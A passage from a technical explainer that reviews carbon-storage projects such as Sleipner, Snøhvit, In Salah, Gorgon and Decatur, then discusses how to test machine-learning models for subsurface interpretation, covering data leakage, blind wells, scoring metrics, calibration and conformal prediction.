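| Gorgon, Australia, from 2019 | 3.3–4 million tonnes a year | 1.33 million tonnes in 2024–25 | A$265 per tonne instead of A$70 |
| Decatur, United States, second well permitted in 2017 | Gas stays below the Eau Claire seal | 2,670–3,940 tonnes rose through a monitoring well | Repairs to two wells and two new ones |

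Sleipner met its most important forecast. By 2015 Statoil had injected more than 15 million tonnes of CO2, and Paasch reports that gravity surveys confirmed it was in the Utsira sandstone. But it took an unexpected path through the shales. In *Lessons learned from 14 years of CCS operations* (2011), the operators of Sleipner, In Salah and Snøhvit write that geology they learned about during the projects strongly controlled the plumes. Some of the modelling that Paasch cites could reproduce Sleipner's plume only by assuming that the shales were fractured. Misjudging the path did no harm because the thicker seal above the sandstone held. It could have been serious if an operator had relied on one of the thin shales as the main seal.

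*Pressure and Geomechanical Response to CO2 Injection at Snøhvit, Norway* describes an unexpected pressure rise in the Tubåen formation that led to a considerable cut in its estimated capacity and the end of injection there. The formation consists of poorly connected old river channels. Faults may have divided it further, but the pressure after injection stopped indicated that the compartment was not completely closed. *Pressure effects caused by CO2 injection in the Tubaen Fm* attributes the pressure rise mainly to the limited volume and uneven rock. Statoil also suspected that salt was clogging the rock near the well, so it flushed the rock weekly with a mixture of glycol and water.

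In 2011 Statoil opened the same well to a shallower formation, the Stø, where fluid moves more easily. Injection was stable afterwards, and the total reached 2.9 million tonnes by the end of 2014. Statoil puts the amount in the Tubåen at 1.1 million tonnes, while *Pressure effects* gives 1.6 million. Monitoring helped with the decision. The repeat seismic survey suggested that 80 per cent of the gas was entering through the lowest opening in the well, close to the 81 per cent given by a flow measurement. Paasch lists "a good 'Plan B'" among the lessons, and Snøhvit had one because a second suitable formation happened to lie above the first.

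The storage rock at **In Salah** was much thinner, about 20 metres of sandstone with roughly 15 per cent pore space, according to *Monitoring and Modeling Caprock Integrity at the In Salah Carbon Dioxide Storage*. The operators, BP, Sonatrach and Statoil, drilled three horizontal wells across the main direction of the fractures to make injection easier. Before they began, they had not established in detail how existing fractures would affect the flow. In 2005 they presented a plan for 1 million tonnes a year at a cost of $100 million (CSLF, *In Salah CO2 Project*, 2005).

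The operators suspended injection at In Salah in June 2011, according to MIT's *In Salah Fact Sheet*. The University of Edinburgh's *In Salah Details* attributes this to concern about the seal and adds that nobody had reported a leak. Injection had not restarted by January 2017. *Geomechanical behavior of the reservoir and caprock system* (White, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2014) describes the seal as 950 metres thick, so its thickness alone did not remove the concern. A $100 million investment comes to about $6 per tonne if a site stores 17 million tonnes, but $25 if it stores 4 million. In their own review, Ringrose, Mathieson and Wright recommend detailed study of both the reservoir and the rock above it, regular risk assessments and a flexible design.

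Gorgon has stored far less carbon dioxide than planned. The early trouble came from the wells that pump water out of the storage formation, not from the injection wells. Chevron, the operator, expected the pressure to rise and drilled the water wells to relieve it, but they produced sand that the surface equipment could not handle. In December 2020 the state regulator limited injection to 43 kilograms per second, or 1.4 million tonnes a year, while the pumping system was out of action, according to Chevron Australia's *Low Emissions Technology Demonstration Fund Annual Report* (2021). Chevron saw no decline in the injection wells' performance, and it injected 2.26 million tonnes in the year to June 2021.

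The shortfall continued after Chevron installed sand filters. In 2021–22 it injected 1.65 million of the 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that came up with the gas. PE Media Network's *Gorgon injected a third of carbon dioxide last year* reports that Chevron blamed the regulator's limit and low water production. The project's approval had required Chevron to use all practicable means to inject at least 80 per cent. *Gorgon shows CCS aims are built on technical uncertainty* (Morrison, 2025) puts the share injected in 2024–25 at 25 per cent. Morrison works for IEEFA, an institute critical of carbon storage, but takes the storage figures from Chevron's own data. The cost of A$265 per tonne is Morrison's calculation and depends partly on how the building costs are spread over time.

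Chevron still expects the system to keep more than 100 million tonnes out of the air over its life and had injected just over 11 million by May 2025, according to Chevron Australia's *gorgon CCS fact sheet* (2025). At the 2024–25 rate, the rest would take about 67 years. The Government of Western Australia's *Application for Works Approval Amendment* (2025) mentions approval for further work on the injection system and allows support for work on the wells until the end of 2027. In November, *Giant Australian oil and gas project released massive methane cloud* (Bunch, 2026) reported that the project had vented methane to ease pressure on its faulty carbon capture system. That suggests continuing equipment trouble, but it isn't evidence about the storage rock.

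At Decatur, Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a food-processing company, injects carbon dioxide from an ethanol plant into the Mount Simon sandstone, 1,700 to 2,100 metres down. The reported cause of a leak there was corrosion in a monitoring well, not a failure of the natural seal. Salty water full of carbon dioxide made holes in the well's steel tubing. Gas and brine then travelled up the tubing and out through openings that ADM had made above the seal to take samples. ADM's *Description of Required Actions Identified and Completed for VW#1 and VW#2* (2025) dates the movement to between January 2022 and November 2023. A flow model of the rock would not have predicted this leak unless it included the damaged tubing.

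EPA alleged that ADM broke its permit by letting fluid move and by failing to monitor the well after its pressure gauges stopped working. ADM agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations. EPA (2025) found no threat to drinking water, because two sealing layers and almost a mile of rock separate the leaked fluid from the sources people use. ADM replaced the tubing with a more resistant alloy and repaired a second monitoring well, which had let a small amount of brine rise. E&E News' *EPA finalizes order on carbon leak as ADM plans to restart injections* reports that EPA cleared ADM to resume injection in August 2025.

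These five cases show that early estimates of pressure and injection rate can be badly wrong even when the gas stays underground. They do not show how often storage fails. People study Snøhvit, In Salah and Decatur partly because something went wrong there, and uneventful sites attract less attention. The five sites also hold only a small fraction of the CO2 stored worldwide, which *US Leads Global Surge As Underground CO2 Storage Reaches 43.6M Tons* (George, 2026) puts at 421.7 million tonnes by the end of 2024.

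### How storage differs from oil

An exploration well usually shows within months whether the forecast of oil or gas was right. A storage forecast covers decades, and problems can appear late. The pressure problem at Snøhvit ended injection into the first formation after three years, and concern about the seal at In Salah stopped injection after seven. At Decatur, gas began to leave the permitted zone in January 2022, but fluid samples did not confirm it until March 2024. A network that predicts pressure too confidently could therefore stay in use for years before anyone had the evidence to correct it.

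Storage operators also have fewer wells to learn from than oil companies, and they have good reason not to drill more, because each well through the seal is another possible leak path. Only four wells reach the storage rock within Decatur's permitted area, and two of them let fluid up past the seal. Eighteen monitoring wells helped in the simulated test at Sleipner, but at a real site the operator would have to keep 18 more holes sealed. A storage operator with four wells can hardly set some aside as a blind test of its models, as an oil company can, and still have enough for training.

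Mistakes can be hard to reverse even after the operator finds them. ADM considered pumping the leaked fluid back out, but estimated that removing about half of the carbon dioxide would take three years and that almost all of the gas removed would escape into the air. It decided to leave the fluid in place. Its own modelling predicts that the fluid will move little or not at all over the next 100 years, but this is another forecast that nobody can check soon.

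An oil company that drills a dry well loses mainly its own money. When a storage site falls short, residents who rely on groundwater and taxpayers who helped fund the project may bear part of the loss, depending on the permit and liability rules. Australian taxpayers contributed A$60 million to Gorgon. In 2024–25, Gorgon failed to store 3.9 million tonnes of the carbon dioxide that came up with its gas, and the effect on the climate reaches people beyond Chevron.

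## Testing a model on wells and surveys it has not seen

A company that buys an interpretation model wants to know how well it will work where the geology is not yet known. Developers estimate this by withholding some of their labelled data, training the model on the rest, and scoring it on what they withheld. The score depends heavily on whether they withhold scattered readings, whole wells, or whole areas and surveys. In the strictest test, they record a prediction before anyone drills the well that will check it.

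### Random samples

The easiest test is to shuffle all the readings, train on 80 per cent of them and test on the other 20. This works when the examples are independent, but readings from a well are not. At a spacing of 0.152 metres, a uniform bed 10 metres thick gives about 66 nearly identical readings. A random split puts about 53 of them in the training set and 13 in the test set, and each test reading has a 96 per cent chance of having a training reading directly above or below it.

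A model can do well by memorizing labels if the test depths come from the same wells as the training depths. For example, a program could ignore the logs and give each test depth the label of the nearest training depth. In a well made up of 10-metre beds, it would get about 98 per cent of the test readings right, with errors only near the boundaries. It would be useless in a new well, where it would have no labels to copy. Statisticians call this leakage, meaning that the model benefits from information it won't have in real use.

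Abdimanap, Bostanbekov and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Neural Network Methods for Reconstruction and Classification of Texture Images*, tested a network that sorts photographs of core into nine classes, including clay, coal and several kinds of sandstone. The photographs showed 2,190 one-metre lengths of core from 16 wells in a single deposit in Kazakhstan. The researchers cut them into patches 100 pixels high, moving 20 pixels each time, so neighbouring patches shared 80 per cent of their content. When they split the patches at random into training and test sets, the network classified 93.7 per cent correctly. When they trained the same network on 14 wells and tested it on the other two, it classified 50.8 per cent correctly.

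Some of that drop may have come from harder rock in the two test wells, but the lower figure is still the better guide to a new well. Even 50.8 per cent overstates the network's skill. A third of the test patches were clay, so a program that always answered "clay" would have scored 33 per cent, and two of the nine classes were broken core and blank image, which are easy to recognise. Another network in the study scored 48 per cent overall. Calculated from the published results without those two classes, its score falls to 42 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for always answering "clay". Abdimanap and colleagues now present their system as a screening aid.

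Neighbouring slices of a seismic image are also very similar, and *A Machine Learning Benchmark for Facies Classification* (2019) warns that choosing test slices at random gives artificially good results. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) measured the same effect in 3D medical scans cut into slices. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, average scores were 0.07 to 0.43 higher when researchers split the data slice by slice than when they kept all slices from the same scan or patient in one set.

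A random split fairly tests only how well a model fills small gaps in logs from wells it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that rebuilding a whole missing log is much harder, especially in another basin.

### Whole wells

Developers test a model on blind wells, which they keep out of training entirely. A good score shows that the model can work in another well in the same area, but not that it will work elsewhere. GEO ExPro describes checking a model on its own training wells as a trivial quality control that can produce nearly perfect matches. It notes that explorers often have too few wells to set a fifth of them aside for blind tests.

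When only a few wells are available, developers can withhold each one in turn and train on the others. *Performing a blind well test* did this for all 26 wells in a data set to check sonic logs interpolated from the surrounding wells. Every well serves as a test, but the 26 results are not fully independent because they share almost all their input data.

Two wells with different names can be nearly identical, for example when a crew drills one out of the side of the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept wells in the same data split if they shared a base name or lay within 3 kilometres of each other. They finalised the model's design using 10 validation wells, then used each test set once.

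The choice of blind wells can change the result a lot. In *Expert lithological labels do not improve learning*, Aiken, Gilpin and Becker (2026) used measurements on cores from 296 boreholes, mostly in marine sediment. They withheld a tenth of the boreholes and trained a model on the rest, and did this 30 times with different splits. They report the spread between the 30 results as a finding because it shows how much boreholes differ. Before they removed 133 impossible density values, 0.056 per cent of the total, the median R² for reconstructing the measurements was 0.997, but two splits gave −82 and about −600,000. A team that made only one split would probably have missed the problem.

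Blind wells also lose their value if developers repeatedly test models on them. The *executive summary machine learning driven exploration workflow accelerator*, on the website of the Norwegian Offshore Directorate (Sodir), describes a project that chose models by their training scores, their blind-test scores and a geological sense check, then applied the porosity and water-saturation models to 545 wells. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the chosen model's blind score is likely to be too high. Suppose 20 models would each get 75 per cent right in the long run, and luck typically moves each test score about 4 points up or down. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82 per cent on average. The inflation is smaller if the models all do well on the same wells. Testing the chosen model on a second set of wells, not used until the choice is final, gives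 a fair score.

Leakage can also occur while developers prepare the data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) lists several causes, including duplicates and using test data to choose inputs or fill in missing values. Developers also often scale each measurement by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. To avoid leakage, they should calculate both numbers from the training set alone.

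Lewiński, Michalak and colleagues (2026) found in *The impact of data preprocessing in machine-learning models* that scaling can affect where a model draws faults. When they recalculated the two scaling numbers for each data set, their detector could classify the same place differently depending on whether they ran it on the whole study area or only part of it. Using the training set's numbers for every data set solved this. But the method they recommend still splits the data at random, so pieces of one geological surface can end up in both the training and test sets. One of the methods they rejected avoided this by keeping each surface in a single set.

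### Whole areas and surveys

Withholding an area tests whether a model can handle geology it was not trained on. The 2019 facies benchmark withholds two blocks of a Dutch North Sea survey, one of which contains a large body of salt that is absent from the training block. The test is still fairly easy, because test line 299 lies right beside training line 300 and the whole survey was recorded and processed in the same way.

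A separate survey removes those similarities, and fault detectors often lose most of their score when tested on one. Dou and colleagues call evaluation the weakest link in the field's scientific infrastructure. They consider blind tests on several withheld surveys the only credible way to measure whether a model transfers. For a foundation model, the developers also have to show that the test survey was not in the pretraining data, which they can't do without disclosing those data.

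Wells far from the training data are not necessarily harder for a model to predict. One of Zhang and colleagues' test sets had 10 wells that were 8 to 35 kilometres from every training and validation well. When filling gaps, their model had a typical density error of 0.059 g/cm³ on these wells, compared with 0.066 g/cm³ on test wells chosen without a distance rule. However, the distant wells had to have log statistics within the range of the training data, so the result does not show how well the model would work on unfamiliar rock.

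A test can also be too hard for its purpose. If a company plans to use a model only in new wells a few hundred metres from old ones, withholding a whole region will make the model look worse than it will be in use. *Leaky data in geoscience prediction* (2021), a personal blog post, reports that a model's error rose by about 50 per cent when clusters of nearby wells were withheld instead of random records. The post suggests judging a test by how realistic it is rather than by how difficult it is.

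*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) applies the same reasoning to soil tests. In its example, a classifier gets 92 per cent right on a random split of 200 soundings from five sites. The split puts about 32 soundings from every site into training, so the score does not estimate accuracy at a sixth site. Training on four sites and testing on the fifth, with each site left out in turn, would give that estimate.

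### Predictions sealed before drilling

A test on a survey that is new to the model can still be biased if the developers adjusted the model after seeing its results there, or if the interpreter who made the labels knew what the wells had found. A sealed prediction rules out both problems. Before drilling, the company runs the model, records the expected depths, rock types or chance of success, and gives the dated file to someone outside the project. Nobody can then change the prediction, or drop it if it turns out to be wrong.

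There appears to be no published test of this kind for a machine-learning interpretation model, though companies may have run some privately. Human forecasts are better documented, in the Norwegian look-backs and in the DHI Consortium's library. A DHI, or direct hydrocarbon indicator, is a seismic feature that may mark oil or gas. Geophysical Insights' *Relating Seismic Interpretation to Reserve / Resource Calculations* reports that 41 oil companies have helped the consortium develop a common method for estimating the chance of success from these features, and that its library contains drilled prospects. Researchers could test a model on that library, but they would have to show that the model's training data contained nothing learned from those wells.

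Sealed tests are slow if each well is scored only as a success or failure. Suppose half of exploration wells succeed now, and 60 per cent of a model's choices would. It would take about 150 wells to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Norway completed 40 wildcats in 2025. At that rate, the test would take nearly four years even if the model chose every well. Testing predictions of depth or of a whole density log provides more information per well and can reveal a large error much sooner.

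Like the look-backs, these tests leave out the prospects that companies reject. A well also checks only a narrow path through the rock, and most of a fault map lies between wells.

### How many tests a data set contains

The labelled part of the Thebe survey has about 10 billion points but provides far fewer independent tests. A fault two kilometres long crosses 80 slices spaced 25 metres apart, and a network that misses it in one slice will probably miss it in most of the others. If the image contains 30 faults, it provides closer to 30 tests of whether the network can find a fault, and only one test of whether the network works on another survey.

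For wells, a standard formula gives the number of independent readings that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of readings, m is the number in each well, and ρ is the average correlation between the model's errors at two depths in the same well. Suppose a company has 10 blind wells with 10,000 readings each, and ρ is 0.05. The 100,000 readings give about as much information as 200 independent ones. If the model gets 80 per cent right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, not the 0.25 points that 100,000 independent readings would give. Taking readings at twice as many depths in the same wells would barely help, but adding 10 more wells would double the effective number of independent readings.

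Researchers can account for this by treating each well as the unit. Zhang and colleagues calculated their margins of error from 2,000 random resamples of whole wells. Abdimanap and colleagues also resampled, but always from the same two test wells, and they state that their margins don't include the variation from splitting the data differently.

A model's stated ranges are also hard to check with only a few wells. Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent range for the depth of a reservoir in each of 10 blind wells, and 8 of the true depths fall inside. This matches the stated 80 per cent, but the true coverage (the share that would fall inside in the long run) could be from about 44 to 97 per cent. Even if it were 44 per cent, 8 or more of the 10 depths would still fall inside about once in 40 such tests. The company could not tell whether the model was well calibrated, badly overconfident or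 much too cautious.

A company needs 29 hits without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's coverage is at least 90 per cent, because a model with exactly 90 per cent coverage would manage that only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If there is one miss, the company needs 46 wells. At a storage site with only four wells, four hits would show, at the same confidence, only that coverage is at least 47 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Neighbouring wells often share an error, such as a wrong velocity in the rock above, and the company then needs more wells.

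### Choosing a score

A single score can hide the error that matters most, just as high accuracy can hide a failure to recognise rare rocks. For thin faults, Dice penalises small shifts in position heavily, so Quesada and colleagues also used two distance measures. For a predicted set of points P and a labelled set G, they are usually defined as:

Hausdorff = the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other

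Chamfer = ½ (average distance from P to G + average distance from G to P)

Some versions of the Chamfer distance leave out the ½. The table applies the scores to an invented fault, a straight line of 100 points, one point wide. Distances are in points.

| Predicted map | Dice (1 is best) | Hausdorff (0 is best) | Chamfer (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fault, drawn 2 points to one side | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
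| Perfect, plus one false point 200 points away | 0.995 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Perfect, except for a 5-point gap in the middle | 0.97 | 3 | 0.05 |

The first map would probably be the most useful to an interpreter, yet its Dice score is zero. The second map has a terrible Hausdorff distance because of one speck that software could easily remove. The gap in the third map barely changes any of the three scores, but counting connected pieces would reveal it.

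A model's score depends on the reference map as much as on the formula. Synthetic faults allow an exact score, but only for simulated geology, and Dou and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a method can do. Quesada and colleagues warn that expert labels can make a network look worse than it is. If a network marks 100 real faults and the interpreter labelled only 80 of them, the other 20 are counted as false alarms.

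A panel of judges, as in the FORCE fault contest, can rate how useful a map would be in practice. But judges can share a mistaken idea, and they may prefer a tidy map to an accurate one. Panels are more informative if the judges don't know who or what made each map, and if the organisers include a human interpretation for comparison. Where a well crosses a mapped fault or layer, data from the well can show whether the map is right at that point.

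### How often studies use strict tests

No review seems to have counted how many subsurface studies use blind wells or withhold whole areas. *Machine learning for seismic exploration* (Khosro Anjom, Vaccarino and Socco, 2024) came close. It analysed more than 500 publications from 2010 to 2021 and recorded whether each one tested its model on real data and whether it aimed to work on any data set. But its tables rescale the results so that the lowest task in each group gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Among interpretation tasks, estimating impedance gets 0 for real-data tests and tracking layer boundaries gets 1, which ranks the tasks without showing how common such tests are. The review could not compare accuracy because many papers described it only in words and the others used different measures. Its database is public, so someone could add a count of studies that use blind wells or withhold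 whole areas.

Researchers in another field of engineering still split data at random where this is known to cause leakage. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) checked 18 papers from 2025 on detecting defects in machine bearings and found that 8 had used random splits. The sample is small, and subsurface researchers may do better or worse.

### A checklist for buyers and reviewers

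- Find out exactly what the developers withheld, and whether side holes, close neighbours and overlapping slices stayed together.
- Check that the test matches the planned use, such as filling a gap, interpreting a nearby well or starting in a new basin.
- Ask how many models the developers tried on the test data before choosing this one.
- Look at the result for each well or survey, especially the worst.
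- Compare the model with something simple, such as always choosing the commonest rock or drawing a straight line across a gap.
- Count wells, faults or surveys when judging the margin of error, and ignore the number of points.
- Ask who made the labels and what data they had.
- For a fault map, ask for an overlap score, a distance score and a check of whether the faults connect.
- If the company is about to drill anyway, seal the model's prediction first. This costs almost nothing.

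## Measuring and correcting a model's stated confidence

A blind test shows how often a model is right on average. Someone choosing a well location also needs to know how likely the model is to be right at that spot. Most models output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like this probability. Researchers have good ways to check and correct these numbers, but a correction that works on one survey may fail on another.

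### Why a score is not a probability

A classification network's outputs add up to 1, as probabilities do, but training pushes them towards the extremes. For each training example the loss is −log p, where p is the number the network assigns to the correct class. Even after the network classifies an example correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising p. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.051 to 0.010. A large network can reach a high p on nearly all its training examples. It then assigns similarly high numbers to its predictions on new examples, which are wrong more often.

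*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a collection of small photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Late in the larger network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities became less realistic. Deeper and wider networks were generally worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved why.

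### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check a network's confidence, developers sort labelled test points into bins by stated confidence and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the confidence. A well-calibrated network gives points along the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

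ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of points in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 points by rock type. It assigns 95 per cent confidence to 600 of them and gets 80 per cent of those right, and it assigns 65 per cent confidence to the other 400 and gets 60 per cent of those right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the stated confidence is 11 percentage points too high on average. If a company acts only on the predictions with 95 per cent confidence, the gap is 15 points.

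A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall average for every case. If half of all wells succeed, a forecast of 50 per cent for every prospect has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone choose between prospects. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is lower for better forecasts. The constant forecast scores 0.25, while a forecaster who correctly gives half the prospects an 80 per cent chance and the rest 20 per cent scores 0.16.

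ECE can also hide large calibration errors in small parts of an image. If faults and their surroundings make up 2 per cent of an image, and a network is 40 points overconfident there but perfectly calibrated elsewhere, its ECE is only 0.008. When the labels come from an interpreter, a calibrated confidence of 90 per cent means that the interpreter would agree with the prediction 90 times in 100, but the prediction may match the actual geology more or less often than that.

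### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities, without changing the trained network. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common method. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss or calibration error on labelled data kept out of training. Correcting an overconfident network requires a T above 1. For example, if the raw scores for sandstone, shale and limestone are 2, 1 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the probability of sandstone from 67 to 51 per cent.

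Fitting one number takes very little computation, and the ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their data sets. But the same T applies to every prediction. If a network is well calibrated in the clear, shallow part of a seismic image and overconfident in the noisy, deep part, a single T will make it too cautious in the shallow part or leave it overconfident in the deep part.

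Temperature scaling also cannot undo the effect of the class weighting that fault detectors often use. In the earlier example, weighting raised the output to 0.5 where the true chance of a fault was 2 per cent. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0, and 0 divided by any T is still 0, so the output stays at 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct this because it multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. Subtracting 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 49, the weight on fault points) brings the output back to 0.02.

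### Dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks

Other methods compare the outputs of several networks. If networks that fit the training data about equally well disagree on a new point, the training data did not determine the answer there.

Dropout is a way to get many networks from one. At each training step, the program switches off some of the network's units at random, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off for predictions. If they leave it on and run the same image 20 times, they get 20 slightly different maps, whose spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. This takes one round of training but 20 times the computing for each prediction. The spread depends on how many units the program switches off, and finding a good setting can mean training the network repeatedly. A variant called Concrete Dropout learns the setting during training.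 The main weakness of dropout is that all the maps come from variations of one network, so they tend to share its mistakes.

For an ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting values and average their outputs. They can then calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

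The entropy, H, is highest when p is 0.5. Suppose two networks both put the chance of a fault at 0.5. Their disagreement is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.49 out of a possible 0.69. More training examples of that kind of rock might reduce this disagreement. Each extra network has to be trained in full and run for every prediction, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Because all the networks learn from the same examples, they may confidently agree on a wrong label for salt if those examples contain none.

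A Bayesian network stores a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number and draws new weights for every prediction. Training adjusts the curves to fit the labels while keeping them fairly close to a prior. Calculating the exact curves is not feasible, so the software approximates them. *Facies prediction with Bayesian inference* (Singh, Tsvankin and Zabihi Naeini, 2022) used such a network to map facies in North Sea data and reports that the method at least doubles the number of values to train, slows training and makes the result more sensitive to its settings. The paper's prior is a standard bell curve around zero for each weight. Because it describes the network rather than the rock, a geologist would have trouble saying which geologies it favours.

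An approximation called SWAG takes less computation. It records how the weights fluctuate late in an ordinary training run, fits a bell curve to them, and draws new networks from that curve. Like dropout, it samples only networks close to one solution.

### Tests on seismic images

Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021), in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, made an early direct comparison for fault mapping. They trained U-Nets on synthetic images and tested them on 400 synthetic volumes. They repeated the test after replacing a random 20 per cent of the points in each volume with that volume's highest amplitude, a kind of noise absent from training. In this table, overlap is the number of points in both the predicted and the true fault, divided by the number in either.

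| Method | ECE | ECE with noise | Overlap | Overlap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary loss | 0.0092 | 0.0151 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One network, class-balanced loss | 0.0300 | 0.0642 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.0090 | 0.0148 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Concrete Dropout | 0.0100 | 0.0155 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| SWAG | 0.0097 | 0.0155 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The choice of loss function affected calibration far more than the choice of uncertainty method. Balancing the classes in the loss tripled the ECE, while using an ensemble instead of a single ordinary network lowered it by only 2 per cent. The ensemble had a clearer advantage in noisy images, where it still found more of the faults. All the ECE values look small, probably in part because most points lie well away from any fault and are easy to classify.

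Mosser and Zabihi Naeini could judge the results on three real surveys only by eye. The training images contained no salt, so the salt dome in the Dutch F3 survey should have produced strong disagreement between networks and little uncertainty attributed to noise. The ensemble and SWAG showed both kinds of uncertainty there, while Concrete Dropout showed only the kind attributed to noise. A company that took the Concrete Dropout result literally might conclude that more training data would not help with the salt, when the likely problem was a lack of examples.

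Newer work tries to estimate uncertainty without running many networks. *RADMI* (Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) does this from a single run, using the half of a U-Net that rebuilds the full-size map. For each small area, it calculates the mutual information between neighbouring network layers, which measures how strongly the values in one layer are related to those in the next. Mutual information tends to be low inside a uniform rock unit and high at boundaries, where the network has to combine conflicting evidence.

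Researchers trained a network to recognise six rock units in the F3 survey and tested it on 200 other sections of the survey. They used the uncertainty of a 30-network ensemble as a reference.

| Method | Correlation with ensemble uncertainty | Correlation with actual errors | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 30 | – | 0.715 | 30 |
| RADMI | 0.674 | 0.543 | 1 |
| Entropy of the ordinary output | 0.605 | 0.493 | 1 |
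| Dropout | 0.639 | 0.467 | 20 |

RADMI did better than dropout with a fraction of the computation, but the ensemble was much better at locating errors. RADMI's output ranks places by uncertainty and doesn't give a probability of error, so an interpreter can use it to decide where to look first but can't put it directly into a risk calculation. Since RADMI responds mainly to boundaries, it might also miss a large block that the network has mislabeled with high confidence.

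In *Uncertainty aware pre-stack seismic inversion using probabilistic neural networks*, Morik, Talarico and colleagues (2026) estimate rock properties by combining ensembles with layers that output a range. On two synthetic offshore volumes, they report an expected calibration error (ECE) 44 per cent lower than that of a standard linear Bayesian method, and a squared error 39 per cent lower.

### Conformal prediction

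Conformal prediction turns almost any model's output into a range with guaranteed average coverage, provided that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Developers take n examples that played no part in training and calculate how far off each prediction was, relative to the model's own stated spread σ:

s = |true value − prediction| / σ

For a 90 per cent range, they sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Each new range is the prediction ± qσ, where q is this score. With 99 examples, q is the 90th smallest score. A new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the case has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside its range. This holds even if σ is badly wrong, although a poor σ makes the ranges wider than necessary.

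The method takes little computation but needs labelled examples. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for another kind of model, warns that the ranges can become very wide when there are few examples. If each well counts as one example, a 90 per cent range from eight wells would require the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the method cannot give a finite range. With four wells, it can give a finite range only up to the 80 per cent level.

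The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not hold for a particular input or control what happens outside the calibration data. A method could cover 98 per cent of the values in the clearest four-fifths of an image and 58 per cent in the poorest fifth, and still average 90 per cent. Calibrating each part separately helps if there are enough examples. Nearby rocks also resemble each other, and this spatial dependence can break the guarantee, according to *Conformal prediction*, part of the documentation for the marginaleffects statistics package.

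### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Ovadia and colleagues tested how domain shift affects calibration. They trained networks on two collections of photographs, then tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its ECE rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles performed best under distortion. In a separate test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident answers to images that weren't digits.

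In *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding*, Kumar, Tripathi and Behera (2026) found the same problem with conformal prediction in seismic work. Their six-network ensemble corrects a velocity model estimated by conventional methods. They generated 1,000 synthetic velocity models, using 600 for training and 100 for conformal calibration. On 200 test models from the same generator, the ensemble's ranges contained the true values almost exactly as often as stated. On Marmousi-2, a 17-kilometre synthetic section with different geology, the 90 per cent ranges contained only 41.5 per cent of the true values.

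The spread of the networks' velocity estimates did not indicate how large their errors were. It stayed between 135 and 137 metres per second whether Kumar and colleagues added noise, removed shots (sound pulses) or used the wrong source signal, while the typical error on Marmousi-2 was about 300 metres per second or more.

Their remedy uses the physics of sound waves. They kept some shots out of the inversion and drew 12 velocity models from the predicted range. For each model, they simulated the recordings those shots should have produced, then counted how many of the actual recorded values fell inside the simulated range. Spreading the velocity models further apart first raises this share and then lowers it, as the simulated waves stop lining up with the recorded ones. Making the ranges four times as wide gave the best match and raised coverage to 88.8 per cent, without using the true velocities.

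Across eight versions of the test, coverage after this correction was between 86 and 97 per cent. It was only 83 per cent when the simulation left out part of the physics that had produced the recordings, but the best match was unusually poor, which showed that something was wrong. On sections only 4 kilometres long, the method made the ranges too wide because the waves did not travel far enough to distinguish good velocity models from bad ones. All the tests were two-dimensional and synthetic, so the method's performance on field data is unknown. Kumar and colleagues propose a real marine survey with well logs as the next step.

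### From single points to a whole seal

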